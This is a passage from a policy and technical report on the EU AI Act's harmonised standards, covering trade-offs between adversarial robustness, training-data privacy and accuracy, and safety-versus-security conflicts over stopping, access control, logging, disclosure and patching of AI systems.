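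Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the strength of the attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports single models trained to handle attacks of several strengths. One scored 94.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, less than two percentage points below Bunzel's figure for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 89.0% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one brightness step out of 255, 69.4% at four steps and 48.3% at eight. A standard that required 80% accuracy "under attack" without specifying the size of the change would let the provider decide whether this model passed.

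Developers can also choose the balance between accuracy and robustness directly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides errors under attack into errors on inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack, and errors on inputs that it normally gets right but which lie so close to the boundary between classes that a small change flips the answer. Its training method, TRADES, penalises the second kind separately, with a weight that the developer sets. *FrameShield* (2025), a system that detects anomalies in video, gained a little accuracy when trained with TRADES but lost noticeable robustness on every dataset. *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to improve accuracy and robustness at once, but still treats the trade-off as one of the most important flaws of adversarial training.

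### Adversarial training and membership inference

Adversarial training can also make a model leak more about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, correctly guessing that a record was included reveals that the person was a patient there. Models tend to be more confident on their training examples, so a simple attack guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

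Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested how well an attacker could guess whether an example was in a model's training data when the model used one of six defences. They used photographs of faces, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Half the test cases came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 57.4% of the time for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 74.9% of the time for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also reduced the model's accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3%.

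Song and colleagues' new attack for defended models did slightly better, at 75.7%. The attacker alters the record, as if trying to fool the model, and then checks how confident the model remains. A defended model's predictions change less when the altered record is one it trained on, so its resistance to attack reveals which examples it has seen. With adversarial training, the best attack improved from 55.9% to 68.8% on the face images and from 57.1% to 64.5% on clothing.

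These figures are close to a worst case, because the experiment used the threshold that gave the attacker the best result. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) contains a proof that, in a simple setting, adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the changes and of the training set. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a leading attack much weaker against models whose developers had taken standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). Those precautions do not reduce accuracy, so a provider should try them before measures that do. They may be harder to apply successfully alongside adversarial training, which tends to increase overfitting.

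### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee against this kind of leak. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Ignoring that allowance, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a record was used in training at most 73% of the time if ε = 1. If ε = 9, the limit is 99.99%, so the guarantee excludes very little, although real attackers usually do worse.

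In the usual method, the developer changes each training step by calculating a separate adjustment for each example, reducing any that exceed a fixed limit to that limit, and adding random noise to the total before updating the model. The noise hides individual records, along with some of what the model needs to learn.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose under differential privacy, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Accuracy here is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it, so guessing scores 50. With the privacy parameter ε at most 1, a model first trained on labelled everyday photographs fell 17.8 points, from 84.6 to 66.8, while one first trained on other chest X-rays fell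 5.1 points.

But those other X-rays also came from patients, and the guarantee did not cover them. Extending differential privacy to the first stage of training lowered performance by about another five points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried training only a small set of added parameters on two datasets, which roughly halved the performance loss for the model first trained on X-rays. The guarantee also applies to each image rather than each patient, so it is weaker for a patient with several images in the data.

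Chest X-rays may be a favourable case for differential privacy. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that the added noise reduced performance less on X-ray and CT tasks than on tasks using tissue samples, skin images or recordings of disordered speech, largely because the other datasets were smaller or more varied than the X-ray and CT ones.

The average can also hide a much larger loss of accuracy for a small group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With it, at ε of about 6, the model recognised 98% of twos but only 77% of eights.

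A training batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. The model initially had a lot to learn from them, so they produced large adjustments, which the method reduced and then obscured with noise. If eights were as rare in the test set as in the training set, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and a provider that reported only overall accuracy would hardly notice.

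*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the minority group did not always suffer the larger loss of accuracy in two datasets of personal records. In the X-ray study, strict privacy widened the average gap between the best and worst age groups for three of the five starting points and narrowed it for two. One of the two models with a narrower gap was close to guessing for every age group, so a standard should require reporting of each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

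How evenly the accuracy loss is spread also depends on the method of private training. PATE, another such method, trains many models on separate parts of the data, then uses their noisy votes to train a final model. According to *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, PATE spreads the loss more evenly at similar levels of privacy.

### Other interactions among defences

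*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on how a defence against one risk affects other risks. It suggests that overfitting and the memorisation of individual records explain many of these side effects, since many attacks exploit one or the other. The table lists some of the interactions it describes.

| Measure | What it can make worse | What it can improve |
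|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Confidentiality of training data, equal accuracy across classes | Quality of some explanations |
| Removing unusual records from training data | Confidentiality of the remaining records, treatment of minorities | Resistance to poisoning |
| Differential privacy | Resistance to adversarial examples, accuracy for small groups | Resistance to poisoning (disputed) |
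| Explaining individual outputs | Confidentiality of the data and the model | Detection of discrimination |

The most unusual records are often the easiest to identify as members. The second row shows that removing them to protect confidentiality can make other people easier to identify than before, because a model retrained without those records memorises others instead.

The dispute over whether differential privacy protects against poisoning matters for the hiring software in the earlier example, where a business planted 200 fake applications. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) says that it helps, because it limits the influence of unusual records. The 2023 survey is more cautious, since some research attributes the improvement to particular training settings. The formal guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of fake records grows.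 At ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, but five records can multiply it by up to about 148. Against 200 fake applications, the guarantee is practically worthless, though the noise may still help.

A provider that combines defences also has to check that they do not disable each other. Some developers watermark a model by training it to respond in a secret way to certain inputs, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. Adversarial training can suppress these responses and make the watermark useless. Duddu and colleagues used such cases to build a short checklist for whether a later defence overrides an earlier one or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. The checklist scored 86% (averaged over compatible and conflicting cases) on 30 previously unstudied combinations, against 36% for the simple rule of applying each defence at a different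 stage.

The checklist can save a provider some expensive experiments, but it does not cover effects on the model's accuracy, and its creators tested it on only two collections of small images. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring how defences change other risks, makes such experiments easier to run. Its developers note that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions.

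### Testing one model version against every requirement

A standard can't remove these trade-offs, but it can make them visible by requiring the provider to take all measurements on the same version of the model. Otherwise, a provider could truthfully report accuracy from before adversarial training and accuracy under attack from after it. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file, would let an assessor confirm that every result belongs to the version on sale. Retraining would produce a new version and require new measurements.

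The tests also have to reflect what one attacker can do with the whole model. Song and colleagues' results on clothing images provide an example. Suppose the provider must meet three invented limits: at least 90% accuracy, at least 65% accuracy under attack, and no more than 60% correct membership guesses.

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Membership guesses, ordinary inputs | Membership guesses, altered inputs |
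|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 90.9% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| TRADES | 90.9% | 72.4% | 57.0% | 58.8% |

The model with standard adversarial training passes three separate tests. The accuracy team measures 90.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the robustness team measures 68.1% accuracy on adversarial examples. The confidentiality team, using ordinary inputs, finds that an attacker guesses correctly 58.3% of the time. When the confidentiality team uses the robustness team's adversarial examples instead, the attacker guesses correctly 64.5% of the time, and the model fails the test.

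A confidentiality team that developed its tests on the ordinary model would have had good reason to leave this attack out, because it does little better than guessing on that model. The attack becomes useful only after another team has added the defence. A joint test like this would fit naturally in the clause on combined attacks in prEN 18282, although the accuracy limit would still come from another document.

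In this case, the model trained with TRADES meets all the limits in the joint test and is at least as good as the failed model on every measure. On CIFAR-10, however, none of the three adversarial training methods in the same experiments kept the accuracy of membership guesses below 60%. A provider would then have to change the training further, add protection outside the model (for example, by hiding its confidence scores from users) or justify a different balance.

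To support the balancing that Article 9(4) requires, a standard could make providers record why they made their choice. A useful record would include the other versions they tested, the results for each affected group and the assumptions about attackers. Those assumptions can determine whether a defence reduces total harm. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training added about 8 mistakes per 100 ordinary images and prevented about 47 per 100 attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when attackers control more than about one image in seven. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one in 600.

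## Conflicts in system design over stopping, access, records and updates

Safety and security can also conflict outside the model, in decisions about when a system stops, who may control it, what it records and how its provider updates it. Engineers in industrial plants dealt with these conflicts long before JTC 21 existed. They also found many cases in which the two aims are compatible, so a provider should check that there is a conflict before it compromises on either.

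### Four relations between safety and security

Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, reviewed methods for considering both safety and security when designing industrial facilities and assessing their risks. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, write that this survey identified four relations between the two. The earlier waterworks example, in which AI software closes a valve when water looks contaminated, can illustrate all four.

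| Relation | Meaning | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One aim requires the other | The valve protects customers only if intruders cannot reprogram it |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one aim also helps the other | A separate chemical sensor reveals both broken sensors and faked readings |
| Antagonism | A measure for one aim harms the other | Closing the valve at every odd reading lets an intruder cut off the water |
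| Independence | Neither aim affects the other | A clearer warning about frozen pipes does not change who can log in |

The standard example of antagonism is a door. A locked door can trap people in a fire, but an unlocked one lets a burglar walk in. In logical terms, the first harm requires "fire and locked" and the second requires "burglar and not locked", so any change in how likely the door is to be locked makes one harm less likely and the other more likely.

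A door that opens freely from the inside but needs a key from the outside removes most of the conflict, because it separates control of exit from control of entry. When safety and security engineers want opposite settings for the same thing, it often helps to check whether it can be split in two.

There is no established calculation for the remaining cases, so JTC 21 has no ready-made method to offer providers for the balancing that Article 9(4) requires. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that most simply merge older safety and security diagrams, without adding a way to measure a trade-off. Safety and security engineers also calculate probabilities differently. If a lock can fail in two independent ways, each with a probability of 10%, a safety engineer's diagram puts the probability of failure at 19%, while a security engineer's diagram puts it at 10% because it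 counts only the attacker's best option.

No public document from JTC 21 records a dispute among its members over stopping, access, logging, disclosure or updates. The conflicts described here are inferences from the Act, the drafts and experience in other industries.

### Stopping when something looks wrong

When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock opens so that people can leave, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. The designer of an AI system faces a similar choice about what happens when the software encounters something it cannot handle.

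The Act leans towards stopping the system. Article 15(4) suggests fail-safe plans, and Recital 75, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, describes them as mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when certain anomalies occur. Under CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, controls against attacks should instead support continued operation within acceptable risk. Each approach is sensible by itself, but they can conflict because an attacker can create anomalies on purpose to make the system stop. Kolb and colleagues mention intruders who set off a fire alarm to release a lock.

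In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A safety engineer would probably want a car to stop when there is an unexplained object on it, but this behaviour also let anyone with a cone take a taxi out of service.

Safety engineers do not always favour stopping a system, though. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that security staff may respond to an attack by switching the system off and restoring a backup, while a safety-critical system may need to wind down gradually. Security staff may also let an attack continue to study it, whereas a safety engineer sees no benefit in letting harm continue.

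At the waterworks, closing the valve keeps contaminated water out of the mains but also cuts off homes and hospitals. Suppose that three sensors each miss contamination 1% of the time, independently of one another, and that an intruder may control one of them. The rule for closing the valve then makes a large difference:

| Valve closes if | Misses without an intruder | Misses if the intruder silences one sensor | Intruder can close the valve alone |
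|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor raises an alarm | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Yes |
| Two sensors raise an alarm | 0.03% | 2% | No |
| All three raise an alarm | 3% | 100% | No |

Requiring two alarms is a reasonable compromise, but an intruder can still raise the miss rate to 2%. A better solution is to make stopping less disruptive. If a tank beyond the valve holds six hours' supply, the valve can close at the first alarm from any sensor, and staff have six hours to test a sample by hand. An attacker who triggers the alarm then wastes staff time but doesn't cut off anyone's water. However, staff who have tested ten clean samples in a week may stop taking the alarm seriously.

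A provider could easily overlook the risk of an attacker triggering the safe state, because the cybersecurity draft does not treat attacks on availability as a separate category. Requiring providers to work out who could trigger the safe state deliberately, and what they would gain, would fill much of this gap.

### Emergency controls and access control

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output and stop it. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system should, where appropriate, respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override itself. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter how the system is used. A stop button that anyone can reach helps overseers stop the system but may also let unauthorised people interfere with it. Strict access control keeps such people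 out but can delay legitimate users. Kolb and colleagues note that passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during an emergency.

Poland's railways had a stop control that was too open. In August 2023, saboteurs halted more than 20 trains by broadcasting the "radio stop" signal, a series of three tones that makes trains in range brake. The signal had no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it.

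A 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant shows why the controls that change a safety system need stronger protection than the controls that stop it. Intruders used the TRITON malware to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. These controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but it had been left in the programming position. The attack came to light when some of the controllers failed an internal check and shut the plant down. This is a case of mutual reinforcement, because the safety function also exposed the intruders.

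Stopping, restarting and reprogramming a system can have separate access rules. At a waterworks, for example, anyone in the control room could close a valve, but only a supervisor could reopen it, and changing the alarm threshold would require two people and a physical key. The strictness of each rule should depend on the worst harm the command could cause. Closing the valve and holding it open despite an alarm are both "overrides", but holding it open needs much more protection.

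Some hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a record without the usual permission but logs the access for later review. This suits actions whose abuse is tolerable if discovered the next day. It would protect an anaesthetic pump poorly, because a single wrong command could be fatal.

According to its introduction, CEN's draft does not replace the human oversight requirements, so a provider cannot cite security to justify a stop control that staff cannot reach in time. Article 14 does not define "in time", but the provider could derive a limit from the hazard. If contaminated water reaches the first customer ten minutes after it passes the valve, staff must be able to stop the flow well within ten minutes, even if someone has forgotten a password. This is easy to test, and safety and security engineers could do so together.

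### Logs and explanations that help attackers

Logs mostly help both safety and security, since the same record can help to explain an accident and expose an intruder. The two conflict over how much the logs contain and who can read them. The hiring software's logs could hold thousands of people's CVs, and the longer the supplier keeps them, the more there is to steal.

CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, leaves room for a compromise. According to a note in the draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This does not always require a full copy of every input. The hiring software could log the model version, the score, the time, a reference number for the CV and a hash that would reveal any later change to it.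 The CV would stay in the employer's database. An investigator with access to both the log and the database could repeat the decision. A thief who took only the log would get scores without names. However, the employer might delete the CV before anyone complains, so the retention periods for the log and the CV have to match.

The draft has a clause on log protection and privacy, and its examples of events to record include changes in "security status". But the provider chooses the level of traceability based on hazardous situations, and threats and vulnerabilities count as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. A provider that applied this narrowly might record too little about an attack that has not yet harmed anyone.

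Explanations raise a harder problem because they can help attackers as well as overseers. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly. But according to CEN's cybersecurity draft, confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", and an explanation is such an output.

Suppose the hiring software scores each CV by adding up 50 weighted features and a constant. A rival who sees only the scores can calculate all 50 weights and the constant from 51 well-chosen CVs. If the software also shows how many points each feature contributed, one CV that includes every feature is enough.

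Withholding the explanation therefore makes the rival's job 51 times harder, but this gives almost no protection because any employer's account can submit 51 CVs in an afternoon. It would also make the software harder to oversee, so the supplier should show the explanation and assume that rivals can copy the model. For a neural network with millions of weights, copying may take so many queries that the supplier can notice and block it. Detailed explanations are then a greater security risk. The supplier could show each applicant the main reasons in words, reserve the exact contributions for the employer's trained overseers, and limit how many they can request per day.

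### Telling deployers about weaknesses without telling attackers

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is, and Article 13 requires them to describe known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Telling operators that the valve software is unreliable during heavy rain lets them take extra samples, but it also lets an attacker who reads the instructions time an attack for heavy rain.

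Menon and Vidalis describe a safety culture in which professionals widely share information about accidents and near misses. Security specialists also encourage sharing, but they restrict it while a problem is unresolved because the details could help attackers elsewhere.

A confidential warning is unlikely to stay secret if it goes to many customers. If 1,000 plants receive one, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A supplier should therefore write any warning that goes to all its customers as if attackers will read it.

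Deployers usually need to know what can go wrong and what to do about it, but not how to cause it. An instruction such as "If the software and the chemical sensor disagree, trust the sensor and close the valve" protects a plant and reveals very little to an attacker. Sometimes the advice itself reveals how to carry out the attack, for example if operators have to watch for a particular combination of readings. The supplier might then withhold the advice for a few days until a fix is ready, provided nobody is exploiting the weakness yet. If attackers already know the combination, there is no security benefit in withholding it from operators.

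Authorities can receive the details through a separate channel. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to national response teams and to ENISA (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). These duties have applied since 11 September 2026, with a 24-hour deadline (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A researcher's private report of a new flaw would not trigger the deadline unless someone was already exploiting the flaw.

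A patch may also reveal the weakness it fixes. An attacker with the old and new versions of a model can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. Plants that have not installed the patch are then in more danger than before its release.

### Security updates and revalidation

This makes security engineers want every customer to install a patch quickly. Safety engineers want to know that the patched system still works, and the more critical the system, the more evidence they need. Past incidents support both of them:

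- In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals in England through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier.
- In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals.

Abbott's pacemakers are a rare case with published figures for the risk of patching. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced an update for about 465,000 of them, because someone nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed them. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. Based on earlier updates, it estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would completely disable a pacemaker, or about 14 devices if every patient had it. It advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit rather than telling everyone to update at once,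 which seems right when the attack is hypothetical and a failed update could be fatal.

The AI Act adds a legal complication with its concept of "substantial modification", which *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines. The paper is from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider, so a waterworks that writes its own emergency patch could take on all of a provider's duties.

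The Act's definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, which could include improvements. A patch that closes a serious security hole surely affects compliance with Article 15(5). Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses for comparison, the test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. That test is better for patches, but a retrained model can reduce one risk and increase another.

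### A patch for the waterworks software

Suppose someone publishes the combination of sensor readings that makes the valve software classify contaminated water as clean. The supplier retrains the model to detect this combination, but the new model also gives slightly different outputs for ordinary readings. A full revalidation would take three months.

In the earlier example, the expected exposure was 96 minutes of contaminated supply a year with the exploit published, and 6 minutes with a fix. These figures assumed 600 minutes of contamination a year, almost all of which the old model catches when nobody interferes. If the new model misses a share m of that contamination, the expected exposure after the update is 6 + 600m minutes, which is less than 96 as long as m is below 15%.

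The supplier can therefore work out how much testing it needs before the patch is safer than waiting. By the 3/n rule, testing the patch on 20 independent recordings of past contamination without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that m is below 15%. Replaying 20 recordings takes hours. Showing that m is below 1% takes 300 recordings, which one plant would need centuries to collect at one incident a year. But 1,000 plants use the software, so the supplier could have enough within months if the plants keep detailed logs and agree to share them. Detailed logs therefore make faster patching possible, although they also give a thief more to steal.

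Passing the first test shows only that the new model is better than an exposed one. It could still miss far more contamination than the old model did before the exploit appeared. A less drastic option is for the supplier to keep the old model and add a rule that closes the valve whenever the published combination appears. The combination occurs by chance once in a million readings, so at one reading a minute each plant's valve would close unnecessarily about once every two years. The rule gives the supplier more time, though attackers will eventually find a different combination.

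A sensible order of work would be:

1. Add the blocking rule, tell the plants to trust the chemical sensor if it disagrees with the software, and notify the authorities if anyone is exploiting the weakness.
2. Replay the recordings on the new model, counting false alarms as well as misses.
3. Run the new model beside the old one at a few plants without letting it control the valve.
4. Install it in stages, keeping the blocking rule in place in case the supplier has to go back to the old, vulnerable model.

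A plant whose chemical sensor is already wired to its valve is well protected even after the exploit is published, so it can wait for the update to be fully revalidated. The choice between leaving a system exposed and risking untested behaviour from an update is hardest for suppliers that built no second safeguard.

The blocking rule and the new model could both legally count as substantial modifications, since CERRE lists changes to input filters and retraining among the changes that may alter a system's risks. The supplier's best protection is to include a plan for updates in the original conformity assessment, because CERRE considers that an update under such a plan would probably not count as a substantial modification. A promise to "fix security problems" would be too broad to limit what the supplier could change, so a credible plan would name the kinds of change, the tests each must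 pass and the worst results allowed. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

The Commission's guide does not require new tests for aspects that a change leaves unaffected, even when the change is a substantial modification, and according to Orrick the same is true of the Cyber Resilience Act guidance. This reduces retesting for the blocking rule, because every reading that does not match the combination gets the same answer as before. It reduces retesting much less for the new model, since retraining can change any answer. Suppliers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to put urgent fixes outside the model when they can.

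The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act may also classify the same update differently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects compliance with that law's requirements. A new model that resists attacks better but misses more contamination might not meet that test, yet still be a substantial modification under the AI Act.

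Testing a single product can miss its effects on other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second was validated with the old scores and may now raise alarms too late. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A security patch could have the same effect, so a provider needs to know which other systems use its system's outputs. The logging draft's clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications would be a natural place to look for such changes.

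The Act's exemption for systems already on the market could discourage patching, because it ends when a system's design changes significantly. If retraining a model to close a security hole counts as such a change, the supplier of an old system must choose between leaving the hole open and bringing the whole system under the Act. According to Orrick, the Cyber Resilience Act does not create this problem, because a substantial modification to an older product does not bring the entire product under that law.

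## Keeping separate standards consistent

A supplier weighing conflicts over stopping, access or updates needs requirements from several standards at once, and different working groups in JTC 21 write those standards. When ETUC described the work in December 2025, WG 2 was responsible for risk management, WG 4 for robustness and WG 5 for cybersecurity. WG 3 was following the international document on testing the robustness of neural networks.

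The drafts are also at very different stages:

| Draft | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry over, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry since May 2026, publication expected in May 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended in November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy and robustness | New projects since August 2026, no draft open for comment |

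The cybersecurity standard could therefore be final before the robustness draft reaches enquiry. If the two are inconsistent, JTC 21 will have to adapt the robustness draft or reopen the cybersecurity standard.

### One misreading with several possible causes

In the waterworks example, an unusual combination of sensor values makes contaminated water look clean. The same values can reach the software for different reasons, and the reason determines which draft applies.

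| Cause | Where it seems to belong |
|---|---|
| Dirt on a sensor shifts its readings | Robustness (prEN 18229-5) |
| The water really has this unusual chemistry | Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) or robustness |
| An operator, tired of false alarms, types in a value for a noisy sensor | Foreseeable misuse (prEN 18228) |
| An intruder steals a password and sends false readings | The false readings belong to prEN 18282, but the stolen password is outside it |
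| A technician with a valid login sends false readings to cause harm | Unclear |

The technician is a difficult case because CEN's cybersecurity draft is about attacks by "malicious third parties", and an employee with a valid login may be malicious but is not obviously a third party. prEN 18228 covers intentional misuse, so it could cover this case, but only if the supplier considers sabotage by staff reasonably foreseeable.

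The cybersecurity draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a small change to the input and an unwanted result, but no intention. Taken literally, it includes a sensor reading that dirt has shifted slightly. A note reserves the term "adversarial attacks" for inputs that someone has crafted or selected.

The supplier has to consider all these causes before release, so the main question is whether anyone tests for the misreading. Suppose the robustness team adds random disturbances to 10,000 recorded readings. If the combination comes up by chance once in a million readings, the team has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The security team, following the definition of an adversarial example, changes each value by at most 5%, but the combination only appears when one value changes by 30%. Both teams report no failures, so the risk managers have no reason to look further.

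The supplier could avoid this by listing failures by effect instead of cause. "Contaminated water classified as clean" would be a single entry with one person responsible, and each team would add the causes it knew about and the tests it had run. Anyone reading the entry could then see that nobody had tested large, deliberate changes. The list would also help after an incident, when the supplier may have to act before it knows whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

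### What the references between drafts settle

A standard can make part of another document binding by listing that document as a normative reference. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft has only one normative reference, to prEN 18229-1, under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". By 28 May 2026 that title was out of date, because JTC 21 had moved transparency and human oversight into separate parts.

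If the risk management draft relies only on the logging requirements, correcting the title is enough. But a provider may also have to inform and train the deployer to reduce a risk, and the requirements for this could well be in the parts on transparency and human oversight. If they are, the drafters need to add references to both parts.

The reference also has a placeholder, "20XX", for the year of publication. Under the draft's rules, a dated reference applies only to the edition cited. The Commission generally expects harmonised standards to use dated references, because otherwise a standards body could change what a cited standard requires without a new Commission decision. But if JTC 21 later revises the logging standard, the risk management standard will still refer to the old edition until somebody amends it.

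The risk management draft has no binding reference to the cybersecurity draft, and no heading in its contents list mentions security. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, does link to risk management. Its Clause 9.3, which is less than a page long, ties risk acceptance to the whole system's risk controls.

Security findings should therefore feed into the provider's overall risk management, but it is less clear what happens if the safety and security teams disagree. Security engineers at the valve supplier might accept a weakness because exploiting it takes rare expertise, while safety engineers might reject it because a successful attack could make a whole town ill. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, so the final decision should belong to the overall risk management process. prEN 18228 would be the natural place to state this.

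The safety engineers also have to report back to the security team. If they decide that the valve should close at the first alarm, someone has to check whether an intruder could trigger that alarm. The order of steps in prEN 18228 closely resembles that of ISO 14971, the medical device standard. ISO 14971 has a separate step for risks that arise from risk controls, but prEN 18228's contents list has no heading for it. The requirement may be part of another clause, but it should have its own clause, because a provider would be most likely to notice at this step that a safety measure weakens security.

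The drafts also use some words differently. In prEN 18282, the cybersecurity draft, a "control" limits the consequences of an attack over time, and prevention is a separate task. In prEN 18228, the risk management draft, "risk control" covers the whole hierarchy of measures, starting with removing a hazard through design. In the cybersecurity draft, an "incident" includes events that could compromise the system, even if they don't. The risk management draft defines only a "serious incident", which involves an outcome such as death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier that told all its staff to "report incidents" could get very different reports from its safety and security teams.

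### What JTC 21's remedies have achieved

JTC 21 expected problems like these. In December 2025 ETUC reported that a technical coherence group within WG 1 anticipated "inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps" between the working groups' documents. It had agreed on three kinds of work:

- dealing with technical issues that affect several groups
- finding common terms, and looking for gaps in the wording of requirements
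- using specific examples to check how requirements pass from one project to another.

Working through examples seems the most promising way to keep the standards consistent. Following a possible misreading through the drafts might reveal that two teams had both left it untested, which comparing definitions would not.

The drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 suggest that the committee had made some progress. The risk management and cybersecurity drafts both use the Act's definition of risk, and they define "AI system" and "provider" almost identically. But the outdated title, the two meanings of "control" and the cybersecurity draft's second definition of risk remained. The groups can still correct these after the enquiry, but the calendar JTC 21 adopted in November 2025 strictly limits the time for resolving comments, which makes corrections harder when two groups have to agree on them.

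JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, TR 18347, which will describe how the standards relate to each other and to the Act, and explain the main terms. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* names Patrick Bezombes, who co-wrote the 2023 report for ENISA, as the convenor for TR 18347. JTC 21 had expected to start the enquiry on it in early 2026, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

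A good overview would save suppliers a lot of work, since they otherwise have to work out how the standards relate from several documents. But TR 18347 will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. If two standards conflict, it can explain what the drafters intended but cannot change either text.

WG 2 also planned to start a catalogue of AI risks in 2026, using material it had left out of the risk management standard to finish that standard sooner. If the catalogue listed attacks alongside accidents, safety engineers would be more likely to consider both, even without a binding reference.

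WG 5's cooperation with ETSI, ENISA and JTC 13 has had a more visible effect. The cybersecurity draft takes several definitions from ISO/IEC 27000 and its second definition of risk from the Cyber Resilience Act. These definitions make it more consistent with other cybersecurity documents but less consistent with the risk management draft. It replaces the Cyber Resilience Act's "likelihood" with the AI Act's "probability", which reduces the difference slightly.

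The cooperation has not produced a single European approach to AI security, since ETSI has also published its own standard, EN 304 223.

JTC 13 handles consistency differently for the Cyber Resilience Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Special Working Group on Cyber Resilience Act*, one group writes the general standards and also supports coherence between them and the standards for particular products. The people checking consistency therefore know the general text well and can change it if it causes problems. JTC 13 also put the common vocabulary in a separate standard, which its draft on general principles makes binding. In JTC 21, the risk management and cybersecurity drafts each reproduce their own definitions, so changing a shared term means editing at least two documents.

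### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts towards Article 15

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It would probably cover the valve software if the supplier sells it for installation at waterworks. It generally does not cover software offered only as an online service, which could exclude the hiring software, and it exempts medical devices. Providers of many high-risk AI systems therefore cannot use it to show compliance with the AI Act.

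For products that both laws cover, Article 12 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lists the three conditions under which compliance with it also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements.
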